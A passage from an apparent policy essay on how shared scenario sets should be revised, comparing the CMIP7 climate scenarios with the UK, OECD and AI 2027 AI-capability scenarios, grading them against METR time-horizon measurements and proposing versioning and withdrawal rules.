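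The other defence is that the carbon cycle could turn moderate emissions into a high concentration. Meinshausen and colleagues accept that very high pathways may still be useful for stress tests, as a stand-in for current policies combined with an unusually strong climate response. But these pathways have the wrong emissions for that purpose, and their air pollution and land use may be wrong too. A better test would be to run moderate emissions through models in which the carbon cycle can respond.

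RCP8.5 was a poor baseline, as its critics argued, but its defenders were right that severe warming remained possible. Much of the dispute arose because one path had to represent both high emissions and a strong climate response.

### The next climate set

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the replacement, which has seven scenarios.

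| Scenario | What happens to emissions |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as the designers find plausible |
| High-to-Low | Much like High until mid-century, then down to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue |
| Medium-to-Low | Governments act late and reach net zero CO₂ around 2100 |
| Low | Net zero CO₂ around 2070, with warming likely to stay below 2°C |
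| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by a wider margin, then large-scale CO₂ removal brings it down |
| Very Low | Cuts as fast as the designers find plausible, with warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The High scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, which Van Vuuren and colleagues attribute to cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. In a draft from January 2025, they wrote only that the plausibility of such high emissions "has been questioned", but in the final version they wrote that these emissions "have become implausible". They use "plausible" to mean that the likelihood isn't negligible, admit that this is a subjective judgement, and still assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

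The dispute about coal is not fully resolved. Fossil fuel use in the new High scenario still considerably exceeds today's known reserves, though not the estimated total in the ground. The team also states that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy baseline for the other scenarios.

The low end of the range also changed, because many of the low CMIP6 paths assumed emissions for the 2020s that no longer match actual emissions. Some temporary warming above 1.5°C now seems unavoidable, so several of the new scenarios explore what happens when warming peaks and then falls. Comparing Very Low with Low-to-Negative, for example, can show which kinds of damage are reversible and how much more damage a higher peak causes.

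Most of the new runs will start from CO₂ emissions instead of concentrations. This answers the carbon-cycle defence of RCP8.5, because a model with a weak carbon sink can now produce severe warming from moderate emissions. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* gives central estimates of warming in 2100 from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C, but reports that warming could still exceed 4°C. Modelling groups will also run the Medium scenario from fixed concentrations to measure the effect of starting from emissions.

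In 2024, Meinshausen and colleagues proposed "representative emission pathways", which would likewise start from emissions but remain separate from any particular society. Four would cover decisions that governments still face. Two of these return warming to 1.5°C, one after immediate action and one after delay. Of the other two, one follows governments' stated goals and the other their current policies. The proposal also includes two "worlds that could have been". In one, emissions are far above what current policies imply. In the other, the world began cutting emissions fast enough in 2015 to stay below 1.5°C. Neither can happen any more, but they would show what existing policies have prevented and the harm done by delay.

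Some researchers also want a "live" database of scenarios. For its last report on cutting emissions, the IPCC assessed more than 2,000 scenarios, and screening them took a lot of time. A newer database checks each scenario against recorded emissions and energy use for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, and AI scenarios could be tested in a similar way. But a database that keeps changing can't serve as a common input by itself, so someone still has to choose a small set of scenarios from it and freeze it.

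### The UK's revision

The UK government revised its AI scenarios after about two and a half years. It had prepared the first set quickly for a summit in November 2023, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warned that parts of it might soon become dated. The office issued the second set in June 2026, after METR's time horizon for software had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

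An annex pairs each new scenario with the old one it most resembles and explains the main changes.

| Old scenario | New scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, access rises from 1 to 2 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | New story with safer AI; most of the old one moved to Take-Off |
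| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The annex is valuable because it gives reasons. For instance, adoption rises in Transformation Economy because AI could hardly displace so many workers if few firms used it. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints partly because the designers no longer expected AI to disappoint conclusively.

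The scores themselves are hard to compare across versions because they measure different quantities. The new capability scale starts from the much more capable AI of 2026, so Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 doesn't mean the designers now expect weaker AI. In the new set, systems that write nearly all code replace the old set's "moderately capable" ones. The designers also moved limits on computing power and data from the access factor to the capability factor, and split job displacement from adoption.

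Slow Burn's access score is also inconsistent, at 2 in the annex and 3 in the scenario itself. The revision gives four different dates for the first set (2023, January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025). Anyone citing "the UK scenarios" therefore needs to specify which ones, and a version number would make that easy.

### Checking the AI sets against events

The OECD set starts with a length of 137 minutes in October 2025. Under the doubling rules of Hobbs and colleagues, that length grows by the end of 2026 to 4.6 hours if progress stalls, 8 hours if it slows, 9 hours if it continues and 10 hours if it accelerates.

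METR's estimate for February was already 12 hours. Its November measurements reportedly put the best systems at about a working week, or 40 hours, which the OECD's accelerated path doesn't reach until late 2027. Some of the gap comes from changes in METR's tests. But the accelerated path rises only to about 15 hours if it starts from 214 minutes, METR's later estimate for the same AI model.

AI has already passed the stalled scenario on software. The next scenario up, in which progress slows, allows for tasks of two 24-hour days in mid-2030, and AI has almost reached that level more than three years early. But software is only one part of these scenarios. In the stalled scenario, all nine OECD capability scores stay at their late-2024 levels, and a software test can't show whether AI has become better at handling objects or dealing with people. Progress could also still stall in 2027, but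 at a much higher level than the OECD assumed.

The slow scenario that Karger and colleagues gave to economists has fared similarly. In that scenario, AI can do half of the software jobs that take a person 8 hours. A 50% time horizon of 40 hours is well beyond that, but short of the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

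A panel in 2030 could still pick the slow scenario as the best overall match if robots, self-driving cars and novels lag far enough behind. The economists gave that scenario an average probability of 38.6%. That figure needs to be updated with a new survey, but their growth forecasts under each scenario may still be usable.

The lowest capability path in the UK's 2026 revision is close to being overtaken too. In that path, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The latest systems METR has tested do this about half the time, but the UK set doesn't specify a required success rate, so it is unclear whether they already qualify.

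Other scenarios have turned out too fast. The AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* against events and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later put the figure at "more like 75%". A milestone that the story places in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in May 2028 at the first rate or December 2027 at the second. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful for a story in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

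Few designers publish a grade for their own work, and readers can use this one to see how far to shift the dates. The grade would be more convincing if outsiders assigned it using rules fixed in advance, because otherwise the designers choose which predictions to count and how much weight to give each one.

The same method works for the OECD set:

**pace score = time the path needed to reach the measured level / time that actually passed**

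On the OECD's "progress continues" path, software tasks reach 40 hours after about 29 months. AI took about 13 months, which gives a pace score of roughly 220%, or about 190% if the starting point is 214 minutes. These scores aren't directly comparable with the *AI 2027* grade, which combines several measures rather than one. Still, they indicate that AI has progressed faster than the OECD path and slower than *AI 2027* projected, even though the two were published within a year of each other.

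### A revision procedure

These cases suggest five rules for a shared AI scenario set.

1. **Number every version.** The first number changes when a capability path changes, and the second when the designers correct an error. A list gives each change and its reason. Climate researchers already do this for data files. *CMIP7 ScenarioMIP GHG Forcing* (2026), the greenhouse gas data for the new scenarios, is version 1.1.0 and points users to a record of changes.
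2. **State a base date.** Every path starts from the capability measured on that date. The new climate scenarios all start from recorded emissions for 2023, and modellers had to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025.
3. **Choose indicators and thresholds before publication.** The designers announce which measurements would make them withdraw a path.
4. **Keep old paths available.** A withdrawn path stays online under its old version number, with a label explaining that events have overtaken it.
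5. **Replace a measure before it saturates.** The old and new measures run side by side for a while, and the designers publish a conversion.

For the third rule, designers could withdraw a slow path once the lower end of a measurement's confidence interval exceeds the path's final value. The lower end for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, above the four hours in the OECD's stalled scenario, so designers following this rule would have withdrawn the software part of that scenario in the month it appeared.

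A fast path needs a different test, because AI can fall behind it for a while and then catch up. Designers might withdraw it after two yearly pace scores below 50%. *AI 2027* would pass that test so far. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them early stops designers from defending a favourite path when the evidence is against it.

Withdrawn paths remain useful as counterfactuals. For example, an economist could compare actual employment in 2028 with a model's estimate of what it would have been if AI had stalled in 2025. The difference would be an estimate of the effect of later AI progress on employment, although it would also include any errors in the model.

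To follow the fifth rule, designers have to start work on a new test early. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January 2026 tasks. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, designers who wait until the best system reaches 8 hours have less than four months to prepare the new test. If they start when it reaches 4 hours, they have about seven months.

A conversion also needs more than one AI system. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.55 times as long on METR's larger set of tasks as on the older one. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was also shorter on the larger set, at 131 days compared with 165. If both trends continued, the ratio would grow to about 2.3 within a year, and a path converted using 1.55 would then be a third too low.

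### How often to revise

Frequent revision keeps a scenario set current but makes studies harder to compare. Two economists' estimates may differ only because they used different versions of the set.

Slow revision can also leave researchers relying on outdated results. For CMIP6, teams began producing scenario data in 2015, and the last climate runs finished in 2020. By then the first five years of the projections were in the past, and research on the effects of climate change started later still. The IPCC's 2022 report on those effects relied mostly on the previous generation of climate results. A five-year cycle would be too slow for AI, since a time horizon that doubles every 110 days grows tenfold in a year.

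The designers of the new climate set chose relevance over continuity, so they did not try to match the forcing of earlier paths. CMIP6 had included paths that matched the RCPs' forcing, partly so that researchers could compare the two rounds. Van Vuuren and colleagues recommend tracking how the models have changed through the standard experiments run in every generation, such as the sudden quadrupling of CO₂.

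An AI scenario set could use one old path in the same way. Suppose a 2026 study on version 1 finds that AI will eliminate 4% of jobs, and a 2027 study on version 2 finds 7%. If the second team also runs the version 1 path and gets 5%, then one percentage point of the increase comes from the new economic model and two come from the new scenario. Each team has to do one extra run, which takes little effort with most economic models but a lot with a panel of experts.

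Publishing a new version every year, or sooner if a threshold is crossed, seems a reasonable compromise at the current pace. Researchers would keep the version they started a study with and name it in their results. Revision is least disruptive for users who estimate effects at fixed capability levels, as the security specialists did in the cyberattack example. They need to update their estimates only when a path goes beyond the highest level they assessed or when defences have changed.
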